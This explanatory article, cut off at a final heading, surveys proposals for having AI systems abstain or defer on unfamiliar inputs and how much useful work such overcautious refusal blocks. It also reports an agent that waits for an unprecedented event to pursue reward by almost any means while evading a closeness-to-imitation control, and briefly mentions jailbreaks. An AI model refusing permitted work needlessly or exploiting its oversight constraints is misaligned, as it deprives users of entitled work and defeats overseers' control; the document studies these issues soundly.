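# Usefulness lost when capable AI systems refuse all unfamiliar situations

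## What it means for an AI system to refuse unfamiliar situations

Most modern AI systems learn from examples and tend to do worse on inputs that don't resemble those examples. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, unfamiliar or atypical. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a 2026 research agenda by Plaut, describes several cases. Neural networks that had learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

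One proposed safeguard for advanced AI is to have the system hold back whenever an input, or a plan it is considering, is too unlike what it learned from. Rohin Shah, in a comment on michaelcohen's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), summarized the approach as detecting new situations and then having the system do something known to be safe, such as deferring to a human. The main objection is that a system that stops at every unfamiliar input may not be useful enough to be worth running, since new science, engineering and long-range planning are full of such inputs.

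Better training does not remove the problem that the safeguard addresses. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter with only mugs and ingredients, and now finds a vase in its way. The training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the data, but they cannot add every object in advance, and new ones keep appearing.

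### Narrow concepts and the burrito problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, developed an early version of the idea in *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. In his example, someone has a concept in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of it, while 4, 14 and 28 are not. These answers fit several hypotheses, or candidate rules for what the person meant, including "all odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19", "primes from 3 to 19" and the bare list of 3, 5, 13 and 19. The answers alone are not enough to choose between them, but the hypotheses differ in how many other numbers they include. The list has four members, while there are seven primes and nine odd numbers from 3 to 19, and "all odd numbers" also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999.

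A learner that prefers simple rules will settle on "all odd numbers". This is harmless in arithmetic, but a simple rule can do great damage when a powerful system has to produce an instance of its concept. The system then searches everything the concept covers for the highest-scoring instance, which may be very unlike any of the examples. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an old proposal to show an AI smiling faces as examples of the outcomes it should bring about. A simple concept of a smile also covers molecular smiley faces, and a given amount of matter yields far more of those than of people. A narrower concept would cover only smiles on human heads. Yudkowsky does not call this a solution, since a system that kept to familiar ways of causing smiles might still give people heroin.

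His burrito problem shows the advantage of a narrow concept. Developers show a system five burritos and five other things, then ask it for a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that fits the examples need not exclude poison unless one of them is a correctly labeled poisoned burrito. If developers add one with botulinum toxin, the rule may still allow ricin, and if they add ricin, it may still allow radioactive iodine. A concept drawn tightly around the five good burritos excludes all of these because none of the five contained them, so developers need good examples but no longer have to think of every poison.

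The concept can also be too narrow. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest concept of a screwdriver may include absurdly tiny ones, which are cheap to make. The smallest possible concept contains only the 10,000 originals, and a system using it might report that it cannot make any new screwdrivers. The system needs a concept between these two, but the researchers concede that it is not yet clear what a reasonable one would be or whether a natural one exists. *Open-Category Classification* proposes penalizing classifiers for claiming too much of the space of possible inputs. One reader noted that this could lead to the same problem, because a classifier could get a perfect score by labeling everything unknown if the penalty multiplied the error term.

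Researchers openly acknowledge that refusing unfamiliar situations makes an AI system less useful. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, gives the example of a conservative system that may reject perfectly good sandwiches to avoid the riskier mistake of accepting toxic ones. Researchers disagree about how many good options such a system would reject and how much people would have wanted them.

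### The typicality rule, step by step

The simplest way to make an AI system refuse unfamiliar situations is the typicality rule. The system scores how similar each input is to past examples and compares the score with a threshold that its developers set. It acts if the score is above the threshold and abstains, or takes no action, if the score is below it.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this novelty rejection. The usual design is a filter that checks inputs before they reach the predictor. Developers can add the filter to any existing system and easily see why it accepted or rejected an input. But the filter has no access to the predictor's track record, so it rejects unfamiliar inputs even when the predictor would have got them right.

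Jessica Taylor worked out a mathematical relative of the rule in *Conservative Classifiers*, a 2016 post. Acting on an input has an unknown cost, which averages at most 1 over the training data, and abstaining always costs a fixed amount *k*. Taylor asks which policy keeps the expected cost lowest if the unknown costs turn out as badly as those facts allow. The answer is to act on an input *x* with probability

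min{1, *d* · *p*<sub>train</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>test</sub>(*x*)},

where *p*<sub>train</sub> and *p*<sub>test</sub> are the probabilities of meeting *x* in training and in use, and *d* is a constant that grows as abstaining gets more expensive. With *d* at 1, the system acts one time in five on an input that is five times as likely in use as in training. It never acts on an input that could not have occurred in training, however much abstaining costs. The typicality rule swaps this sliding probability for a sharp cut-off.

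Taylor also noticed that if inputs carry timestamps, the system will reject nearly everything, because every new input is later than all the training data. A timestamp seldom matters, but a formula for similarity can't account for that unless somebody chooses which differences count. There is no standard choice, and for molecules alone, the software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) offers 11 methods of testing whether a new compound resembles the training data.

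What the system does after abstaining is a separate decision. It can do nothing, switch to a default that its developers already know to be safe, or defer, which means passing the decision to a human or other overseer and acting on the answer. Plaut would combine these by having the agent ask for help and do nothing, or follow a fallback policy, until help arrives. This works much better for a coffee robot, which can stand still for ten minutes with little harm, than for a vehicle in moving traffic.

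### An AI chemist, coverage and needless abstention

One example is an AI chemist that chooses which compound to make next. Pearce and Ibrahim (2025), in *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants*, built much of such a system for the fragrance industry. One model generates candidate molecules, and another, trained on 1,924 labeled molecules, predicts whether a molecule has a smell. To judge whether a candidate is familiar, they find the most similar of those 1,924 molecules and score the pair from 0 (no shared structural features) to 1 (all the same features). A candidate passes if the score is above a threshold.

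Coverage is the share of inputs on which a system acts without abstaining or deferring. Pearce and Ibrahim had 18,992 candidates, of which 93.0% pass at a similarity threshold of 0.2465, a value derived from the spread of similarities inside the training set. Coverage falls to 68.5% at 0.35 and 55.7% at 0.40, so a seemingly small increase in the threshold, from 0.2465 to 0.40, removes about 7,000 compounds. When they need a single cut-off they use 0.35, which they describe as a round value between the other two. These percentages probably make the rule look less restrictive than it is, because the generator starts from known odorants and its early candidates resemble them.

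Chemists developed the same idea independently of AI safety. They call the region where a model's predictions can be trusted its applicability domain. *ExNCDIA* (2026), which presents a model for predicting a dangerous drug side effect, describes defining this region as a core requirement of the OECD's principles for validating such models. Chemists often use the boundary only to flag a prediction as an extrapolation, whereas the safeguard requires the AI system to stop outside it.

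That stop blocks novel compounds, which are what the chemist's job calls for. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), which had AI agents propose compounds for projects at GSK and AstraZeneca, measured a compound's novelty as 1 minus its highest similarity to the compounds the agents had been shown. By that kind of measure, a similarity threshold of 0.35 rules out any compound with novelty above 0.65.

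Low coverage reduces usefulness mainly through needless abstention, which is abstaining on an input that the system would have handled correctly. *ToxLens* (2026), a study of models that predict toxicity, sorted its test molecules into quarters by similarity to the training set. It scored the models by how often they would rank a toxic molecule above a harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The average score was 0.86 for the most familiar quarter and 0.77 for the least familiar, which is still well above guessing, though the models' stated confidence also became less reliable. A rule that barred the whole least familiar quarter would therefore discard many sound judgments along with the bad ones. The effect of familiarity also varied by test, with the score rising from 0.71 to 0.96 as familiarity increased on one hormone-receptor test but barely changing on the Ames test, which looks for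 chemicals that cause mutations.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier that made 708 mistakes on 10,000 ordinary test photographs, then let it abstain when it was unsure of its answer. It kept 84.82% of the pictures, with an error rate of 2.05% among those. It would have labeled roughly 980 of the 1,520 or so pictures it set aside correctly, so nearly two abstentions in three were needless. When Gogulapati added a measure of distance from the training examples, coverage fell to 80.61% and needless abstentions rose to about 1,410, but the system caught no more errors than before. The result shows that an unusual input is not necessarily one the system gets wrong, but it comes from one small classifier tested on pictures much like its training data, so it doesn't settle how well distance works on truly strange inputs.

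### Three policies

One of the two alternatives to the typicality rule is unchecked extrapolation, in which a system applies the single hypothesis that best fits its training data to every input, however unfamiliar. Systems do this by default. Plaut describes a clear example from CoinRun, a simple video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still skillfully dodging enemies and clearing gaps.

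Ambiguity-based deferral is the proposed middle course. The system keeps every candidate rule that fits its training examples (the "data-consistent hypotheses"), acts on an input when these rules agree, and defers when they disagree. The term is narrower than the "ambiguity rejection" of Hendrickx and colleagues, which also covers cases where the outcome is partly random or the model is too simple to represent its subject accurately.

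| Candidate compound | Typicality rule | Ambiguity-based deferral | Unchecked extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hypotheses agree | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Familiar, hypotheses disagree | Acts | Defers | Acts |
| Unfamiliar, hypotheses agree | Abstains | Acts | Acts |
| Unfamiliar, hypotheses disagree | Abstains | Defers | Acts |

Acting here includes both making a compound and ruling it out. The two cautious policies differ in the middle rows, and Yudkowsky's numbers show that neither row describes a rare case. The number 9 falls among the examples, but "odd numbers" includes it and "primes" does not. The number 1,000 is far from every example, but all the hypotheses exclude it.

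Ambiguity-based deferral also has a weakness, which is that its usefulness depends on the set of hypotheses it considers. If one hypothesis is just the list 3, 5, 13 and 19, no new number can ever fit every hypothesis. Without the list, 7, 11 and 17 fit all three of the remaining hypotheses.

In *To me, the most natural way* (2016), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to the burrito problem with a related idea, which was to weigh many views of what "burrito" means and make the thing most likely to be one, instead of the most burrito-like thing under a single view. Yudkowsky was not convinced that this would give the same protection. If the rejected examples were stale, he replied, the system might push freshness to some bizarre extreme, unless one of its hypotheses happened to be that a burrito can be too fresh. Taylor and colleagues combined the two ideas by suggesting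 that a conservative concept could be the set of unambiguously positive cases.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

Developers train most language models to turn down requests that could help someone do harm, whereas the typicality rule depends only on resemblance to the training data. The rule would allow a well-known poison if it resembles hundreds of compounds in the AI chemist's training data, but would stop a harmless fragrance with an unusual ring structure.

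Pearce and Ibrahim ran a separate screen for reactive chemical groups, such as isocyanates and acyl halides, and threw out every candidate that had one. Of the compounds this screen caught, 81.1% lay inside the familiar domain, so a chemist relying on familiarity alone would have kept most of them.

The two safeguards overlap in one case. Users sometimes get around a model's refusals by wording a harmful request in a way that its training did not cover, and Plaut counts these "jailbreaks" as an adversarial type of distribution shift. Even so, a chatbot's refusal of too many innocent questions is weak evidence about the typicality rule, because the chatbot may have misjudged the harm in familiar questions.

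### The objection

*Safe but useless* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a general accusation that a safety measure makes an AI safe only when developers enforce it so strictly that the AI is useless. Yudkowsky's ideal model of a safe and useless agent is a rock. He also gives the example of safety scissors, which can still do some damage if they can cut paper. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber prevents the damage, but the scissors can then no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that helps only if somebody can name a very useful purpose for cut clay.

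The objection to the typicality rule is that a threshold strict enough to exclude unforeseen dangers will also exclude much of what people would ask the system to do. The excluded work contains most of the value, because a compound worth discovering is by definition one that nobody has made. Developers lose useful work every day and hardly ever see an accident that the rule prevented, so they loosen the threshold until it stops very little, or they remove it. The rule therefore fails as a safeguard, on this argument, even if it works perfectly while switched on.

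Each step can fail independently of the others. The fragrance candidates kept 93% coverage at the loosest threshold, so the rule need not block much, although a threshold that loose may not exclude much danger either. Much valuable work may be routine. Yudkowsky, who described both the safeguard and the accusation, says conservative planning is not meant to cripple the AI. He would have the system flag an unusual step for a person to check when it looks better than the familiar alternatives.

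The prediction about developers has the bluntest support. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that anyone could make an AI harmless by burying its computers in a dozen meters of concrete, but says developers won't. Plaut, who favors caution, also expects commercial pressure to deploy agents that nobody can adequately supervise. But concrete is an extreme case, and the pressure to drop a safeguard depends on how much usefulness it sacrifices. Developers have little reason to drop a rule that sacrifices almost none, and if ambiguity-based deferral gave similar protection at much higher coverage, they could switch to that.

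## How much work a ban on unfamiliar inputs blocks

The coverage of a typicality rule depends on the threshold developers set, the number of input features the system compares, and the number of steps in a task. Long tasks and detailed inputs can bring coverage close to zero even when the threshold looks generous.

### Setting the threshold

For neural networks, a common measure of familiarity is distance from the training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a simple version. A trained network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its features, which work like the coordinates of a point. The system measures how far a new input lies from its *k*-th nearest training example, where the developers choose *k*. It acts if that distance is below a threshold.

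Developers usually set the threshold so that about 95% of familiar inputs pass. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes sorting the distances for the familiar examples from smallest to largest and putting the threshold where a chosen share lies above it. With 10,000 familiar examples and a share of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th distance.

This sets in advance how many familiar inputs the system wrongly blocks, but not how many unfamiliar ones it blocks, because developers choose the threshold without looking at any unfamiliar inputs. In the 2022 paper's tests, the basic method let through an average of 29.15% of unfamiliar images, ranging from 18.50% on one collection to 47.84% on another. A stronger version let through 11.07%.

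When many of a system's inputs are unfamiliar, a better detector lowers coverage. If half the inputs are unfamiliar and the detectors pass inputs at these average rates, coverage is about 62% with the basic method and 53% with the stronger one. If 90% are unfamiliar, coverage falls to about 36% and 19%. Improving the detector won't restore this coverage, because the detector is already correctly blocking unfamiliar inputs. To raise coverage, developers have to loosen the threshold or change the rule.

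### Comparing designs with a natural distribution

In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor instead compares everything the system might produce with what would occur naturally. Her example is a system that prints burritos atom by atom. It learns a probability distribution *b* over possible designs from examples of good burritos. The printer can make only some of these designs, the feasible set *f*, so the system draws from *b* but keeps only designs in *f*. If every design in *f* is harmful, the system will print a harmful burrito, however improbable it was under *b*.

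Taylor's safeguard is to measure how much the restriction distorts the natural distribution. If a burrito drawn from *b* has probability *p* of being feasible, the restricted distribution has −log<sub>2</sub> *p* "bits of unnaturalness". For any other distribution *d* that the system might draw from, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of the largest value of *d*(*B*)/*b*(*B*) over all burritos *B*. When this comes to *k* bits, every cost function *c* that is never negative satisfies

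E<sub>*d*</sub>[*c*] ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> · E<sub>*b*</sub>[*c*],

where E stands for the expected value. The proof is short. No burrito is more than 2<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely under *d* as under *b*, so no burrito's contribution to the expected cost can grow by more than that factor. If the printer can make one natural burrito in 1,024, the system's choice has 10 bits of unnaturalness and its expected cost is at most 1,024 times the natural one.

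Taylor later applied the same kind of bound to quantilizers, which pick at random from the best few percent of a base distribution of actions instead of taking the single best one. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of sampling from the base distribution.

A cap on the number of bits limits how atypical the system's outputs can be, and Taylor acknowledges that it could block nearly everything new. Any new way of making burritos will produce burritos that earlier methods were unlikely to produce, so the system could be left making only near-copies of its examples. Taylor sees no clear way to separate safe departures from unsafe ones, but suggests that developers could raise the cap as they add examples.

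*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) describes how an irrelevant change could reduce coverage to zero. A distant gamma-ray burst raises the amount of carbon-14 in the food supply, so every example burrito is unusually radioactive. By the time the system starts printing, the radiation has faded and no burrito it can make matches the examples. Armstrong calls the resulting unnaturalness infinite. It would be finite, because the learning method Taylor has in mind never gives any design a probability of exactly zero, but a very large value would still block ordinary burritos.

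Giving the system more options could make things worse. If some of the training examples contained scraps of tin foil, the learned distribution would allow for metal, and burritos full of nanomachines that remove ordinary carbon-12 might then count as more natural than plain ones. Taylor replied that nanomachines would themselves be very unnatural. Armstrong answered that the training examples varied in metal but not in radioactivity, and conceded that there might be a better illustration. Even if the nanomachines are far-fetched, the fading radiation causes the same trouble as the irrelevant timestamps in Taylor's classifier.

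More examples also may not justify a looser cap. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an agent that seeks reward while staying close to a learned imitation of trusted humans. Developers use a similar method to keep language models near their original behavior during later training. In a new situation, the imitation has no record of what the humans would do, so it has to give some probability to many actions they would never take, especially simple ones. The agent can therefore wait for an unprecedented event, then pursue its reward by almost any means and still count as close to the imitation.

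Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data barely helps here, even though it should make the imitation more accurate. The closeness limit needed to stop the agent depends on the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, which grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. A limit that was tight at the start would therefore have to stay tight. The proof concerns an idealized imitator that no computer could run. When the researchers trained an agent to stay close to Mixtral, a real language model, the agent exploited the model's tendency not to rule out simple behavior. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

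### Long plans

Taylor's measure also adds up over a series of choices. If each burrito is one bit unnatural, 40 burritos made independently are 40 bits unnatural in total, and the bound on expected cost rises from twice the natural cost to about a trillion times the natural cost. Any rule that a task has to satisfy at every step has a similar effect.

Suppose the rule flags 2% of steps as unfamiliar, each independently. A plan with *n* steps has a 0.98<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing without a flag, which is about 45% for a 40-step plan and about 2% for a 200-step plan. To let half of 200-step plans through, developers would have to loosen the threshold until it flagged only about one step in 290.

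The usual 95% threshold is far stricter than that, because it flags 5% of familiar steps. If the flags were independent, a 40-step plan of only familiar steps would finish without a flag about 13% of the time, and a 200-step plan about once in 28,500 attempts. So a threshold that works well for labeling single photographs may be useless for an agent that works for days.

Real flags are probably not independent. An AI chemist working on a strange family of compounds will meet one unfamiliar step after another, while one making a known product may meet none. When flags cluster like this, more plans avoid them altogether. Each pattern in the table flags 2% of steps on average.

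| How the flags fall | 40-step plans that pass | 200-step plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 45% | 2% |
| In blocks of 10 steps, each wholly flagged or wholly clear | 92% | 67% |
| Only in one plan out of ten, on 20% of its steps | 90% | 90% |
| On every step of a plan or on none | 98% | 98% |

When flags cluster, the additional plans that get through are mostly routine ones. If all the flags fall in one plan out of ten, a 40-step plan in that tenth has about one chance in 7,500 of passing. Developers who looked only at the overall pass rate of 90% could conclude that the rule blocks little useful work, when the system is finishing all its routine plans and almost none of its new ones. If flags were instead spread more evenly than chance, fewer plans would pass than with randomly placed flags. If no 40-step plan ever got more than one flag, 80% of plans would contain one and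 so be blocked.

All of this assumes that a single flag ends the plan. If the system can instead ask a mentor, a human who answers when it defers, and then continue, the number of interruptions matters more than the chance of finishing without a flag. A 40-step plan averages 0.8 interruptions and a 200-step plan averages four, regardless of how the flags cluster.

### Inputs with many dimensions

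A single input can have the same problem, because each of its features is another chance to look unusual. Suppose a system has 99 training examples and receives a new input from the same source. On any one feature, the new input has a 2% chance of being the highest or lowest of the 100. With 40 independent features, it falls within the training range on all of them about 45% of the time, and with 200 it does so about 2% of the time. These are the same figures as for the long plans, even though every input is ordinary.

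Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, make the point with a stricter test based on the convex hull. For pins on a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them, and the idea extends to any number of dimensions. They define a model as interpolating when a new input lies inside the hull of its training examples, and as extrapolating otherwise.

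They draw on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about *N* random examples spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the probability that a new example falls inside their hull goes to 1 if *N* is above 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d*, and to 0 if *N* is below it. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is 2<sup>50</sup>/100, or about 11 trillion examples. The threshold is a rough guide because the theorem describes a limit, but real datasets are far below it. ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, has about a million training images with 150,528 dimensions each in the version the researchers used.

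High-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius contains 99.4% of the volume. New examples therefore tend to land outside the hull of the old ones even when their source has not changed.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in the features of a network trained on ImageNet. They picked some of its 512 features at random and measured what share of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. With 30 features, a system that acted only inside the hull would refuse almost all of these ordinary photographs.

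This argument is stronger against the hull than against the typicality rule. Image classifiers do well on photographs that lie outside the hull, so being outside it is weak evidence that a model will fail. Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will perform, and they hope their result will lead to better geometric definitions.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that Balestriero and colleagues also count too many dimensions. If training examples lie along a curved line, a new point on the curve may sit between two of them but off the straight line that joins them, and so outside their hull. Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that the number of dimensions that matters for the hull is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, even if the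 data form a single curve. Bonnasse-Gahot proposes straightening the curve before checking whether new points fall inside the hull.

He tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits or photographs, each with a last hidden layer of 128 neurons. A second network compressed the 128 values into as few as two numbers and rebuilt them. If the classifier did as well with the rebuilt values as with the originals, the compressed numbers must have kept the information it needed. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four were. At that size, most test images lay inside the hull.

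Compressing inputs into fewer dimensions raises coverage, but it can also make an input look more familiar than it is, and the system may then miss the one difference that makes the input dangerous. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies inside the hull of the others, but the drawings no longer showed this. Bonnasse-Gahot guards against such losses by checking that the classifier still works after compression, but that check covers only the classifier's own task. A network trained to tell burritos from sandwiches could discard every sign of botulinum toxin without becoming less accurate.

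When each image was compressed to 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with distance from the training examples as predictors of the classifier's errors. Distance was much more reliable. The classifier often did well on images just outside the hull and made more mistakes on images inside it that were far from any example. This supports distance measures like the nearest-neighbor one, at least for simple networks and test images from the same collections as the training images, but it doesn't show how far from its examples a system can safely go.

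### Learning how far to go

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask whether an agent could find that out without a mentor. In each of *T* rounds, their agent receives an input and either abstains or commits, meaning it follows a policy it already has. The reward for abstaining is always 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit, because a disaster can be far worse than any success is good.

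Inputs are points in *n*-dimensional space. The origin is the most familiar input, and committing there is worthwhile. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The payoff from committing can change by at most *L* for each unit of distance, so similar inputs have similar payoffs. The agent sees a noisy version of the payoff when it commits and learns nothing about it when it abstains.

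The agent is judged by its regret, which here is the total reward it loses compared with making the better choice in every round. The aim is sublinear regret, meaning the average loss per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. An agent that always abstains loses at most 1 per round, so its regret over *T* rounds is at most *T*. Any cautious algorithm has to improve on that to be worth using.

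Liaw and Plaut first prove that a careless start can make an agent's average loss infinite. Suppose extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance from the origin is infinite, even though each input is a finite distance away. Suppose also that the reward for committing is 1 at the origin and falls by *L* for each unit of distance. Compared with abstaining, an agent that commits in the first round loses *L* times the distance of the first input, minus 1, so its average loss is infinite. Later successes can't offset this loss, because regret in each round is the shortfall from the best choice in that round, which is never negative. With small changes, the proof also covers agents that commit only with some fixed probability, or that abstain for a fixed number of rounds before they start exploring.

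They then prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when every input is far from the familiar. Let every input lie at distance *T* from the origin, where *T* is also the number of rounds, and suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, committing always earns a reward of 1. In the second, it earns 1 at the origin and *L* less for each unit of distance, so at distance *T* it loses *LT* − 1. A coin toss decides which world the agent is in, and the agent can't tell until it commits. If it ever commits, it has an even chance of being in the second world, so its expected regret is at least (*LT* − 1)/2. If it never commits, it has an even chance of missing a reward of 1 every round, so its expected regret is *T*/2. With *L* at 1 and 1,000 rounds, these come to 499.5 and 500. Either way, regret grows in proportion to *T*.

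An AI chemist whose compounds were all far from its training data would be in a similar position. It could not learn whether its judgment was reliable without risking the disaster the rule is meant to prevent, and without a mentor its safe coverage would be zero. However, the proof requires inputs that get more distant as the number of rounds grows. If the source of inputs stays fixed, any single finite loss eventually becomes small relative to the number of rounds, so an algorithm that learns could work.

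Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small boxes and keeps a running average of the payoff in each. It commits in a box until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful, even after allowing for noise and for differences within the box. After that, it always abstains in that box. The algorithm therefore commits quite readily inside the region, where the limit on how fast payoffs can change also limits how bad a mistake can be.

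The radius of the region is the natural logarithm of *T*, so it grows with the number of rounds the agent expects to run, but very slowly. It is 6.9 for a thousand rounds and 13.8 for a million. Expected regret is at most on the order of

(*L* + σ<sup>2</sup>) · *T*<sup>(*n*+1)/(*n*+2)</sup> · (ln *T*)<sup>*n*+1</sup> + *T* · *q*,

where σ measures the noise and *q* is the probability that an input falls outside the region. The final term, *T* · *q*, covers the rewards that the agent misses by abstaining out there. For any fixed source of inputs *q* shrinks toward zero as the region grows, so regret is sublinear.

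Whether this guarantee is useful in practice depends on the number of dimensions. The exponent on *T* is 2/3 in one dimension, 11/12 in ten and 101/102 in a hundred, and with an exponent near 1 the bound grows almost in proportion to *T*. The logarithmic factor also grows with the dimension. Over a million rounds in one dimension, *T*<sup>2/3</sup> is 10,000, but multiplying by (ln *T*)<sup>2</sup> gives about 1.9 million, which is more than the agent could lose by always abstaining. If the constants are all 1 and the final term is ignored, the bound falls below *T* only after about 24 million rounds in one dimension and nearly 10<sup>20</sup> in two.

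The algorithm probably does much better than that. Liaw and Plaut ran one-dimensional simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, and it performed well in all four of their settings. In two of these, committing always earned a reward of 1, so caution had no benefit. In the other two, committing was harmful away from the origin. A standard algorithm that explores freely still did well in the one where extreme inputs were rare, and failed badly only in the one where harmful inputs were also common far from the origin. In that last setting, the trusted region of Liaw and Plaut's algorithm still left out about 5% of inputs after 500,000 rounds, a modest loss of coverage. These results are not a good guide to systems with hundreds of features, and Liaw and Plaut say their bound is most meaningful in low dimensions.

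The approach also assumes that danger increases gradually with distance, at a maximum rate *L* that the developers know. A burrito with a trace of botulinum toxin is very close to a safe burrito on most measures of distance, so *L* would have to be enormous to cover this case, and the region in which mistakes are tolerable would be tiny.

### A guarantee for familiar inputs only

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) avoid assumptions about distance in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their system learns from labeled training examples to sort inputs into two classes. It then receives a batch of unlabeled test inputs, which can come from anywhere, including an adversary who knows how the system works. After seeing the batch, it decides which inputs to label and which to reject.

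With high probability, the system makes few errors on the test inputs and rejects few inputs of the kind it trained on. As a rough illustration, suppose it has a million labeled examples and its hypotheses have a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 10. With 99% probability, it mislabels at most about 6.8% of inputs from the test source and rejects at most about 3.4% of familiar ones. The guarantee assumes that one of the system's hypotheses is correct (realizability) and that the correct answers don't change between training and use.

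The algorithm, called Rejectron, starts with a hypothesis that fits the training examples. It then looks for another that fits them equally well but disagrees with the first on many of the test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which they disagree and repeats the search until no remaining hypothesis produces much disagreement. The correct hypothesis is one of the candidates, so if the first hypothesis were still making many errors on the inputs that were kept, the correct one would disagree with it there and the search would have continued. Because Rejectron rejects inputs on which well-fitting hypotheses disagree, it is closer to ambiguity-based deferral than to a typicality rule.

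Developers can choose how strict to be, but being stricter reduces coverage even on familiar inputs. If they allow an error rate of about ε, the guaranteed upper limit on how many familiar inputs the system rejects is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so halving the allowed error rate roughly doubles that limit. More training data lowers it.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the system will accept, and they explain why no one could. Suppose the correct rule labels numbers within some interval positive and all others negative, but every training example was negative. The interval could lie in any gap between the examples. If many test inputs fall in one gap, the system has to reject them or risk getting them all wrong.

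A system's rejection rate in use is provably at most its rejection rate on familiar inputs plus the total variation distance between the distributions of inputs in training and in use. That distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. If 90% of a research system's inputs were of a kind that never occurred in training and the rest were typical training inputs, the distance would be 0.9. With the 3.4% rejection rate on familiar inputs from the earlier example, the system could reject up to 93.4% of its inputs without breaking the guarantee.

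Actual coverage can be higher than this worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues also tested SelectiveNet, an existing neural network that can abstain, after training it on eight lower-case letters. It rejected 21.08% of new lower-case letters and 45.89% of an equal mix of lower-case and capital letters, with an error rate of 0.81% on the mix. If it rejected lower-case letters at the same rate in both tests, it rejected about 71% of the capitals and read most of the remaining capitals correctly.

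## Whether science and engineering depend on unfamiliar inputs

Coverage counts every blocked input equally, but the objection to the typicality rule is that the blocked inputs are worth more than the rest. This depends partly on what "unfamiliar" means. A discovery can answer a new question, use a new method, or combine well-known parts in a new way, and a rule blocks only the kinds of novelty that its similarity measure detects.

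### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game, which commentators at first took for a mistake. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Move 37*, AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a person choosing that move at roughly one in ten thousand.

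That estimate came from a network trained to predict the moves of expert players. Another network, trained on games that AlphaGo had played against itself, predicted the winner from a given position. AlphaGo combined them in a search that simulated many continuations of the game. At each step of a simulation, it chose the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability that a human would play it, *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, *n* is the number that tried this move, and *c* is a constant. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for human-like moves, which shrinks as the search tries a move more often. If two moves have had equal numbers of tries, one with a *P* of 0.0001 gets a thousandth of the bonus of one with a *P* of 0.1. Move 37 must therefore have had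 a very high estimated value to make up for its low probability, as Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out.

AlphaGo thus favored typical moves, but strong results could outweigh that preference. A rule that rejected every move below a set level of typicality would have blocked move 37, even if the cut-off were lenient. The board had about 325 empty points, so a cut-off that excluded only moves with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less would have ruled out at most 3.25% of human choices in that position, and move 37 would still have been among them.

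The move may have been less unfamiliar to AlphaGo than to people. The program had learned from a huge number of games against itself, and a similarity measure that included those games might have allowed the move. Unfamiliarity also hurt AlphaGo in the fourth game of the match, when Lee played a move that the program had considered very unlikely, and AlphaGo misjudged the position and lost. Such errors do little harm in Go, because the worst result is a lost game.

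### An old problem with a new proof

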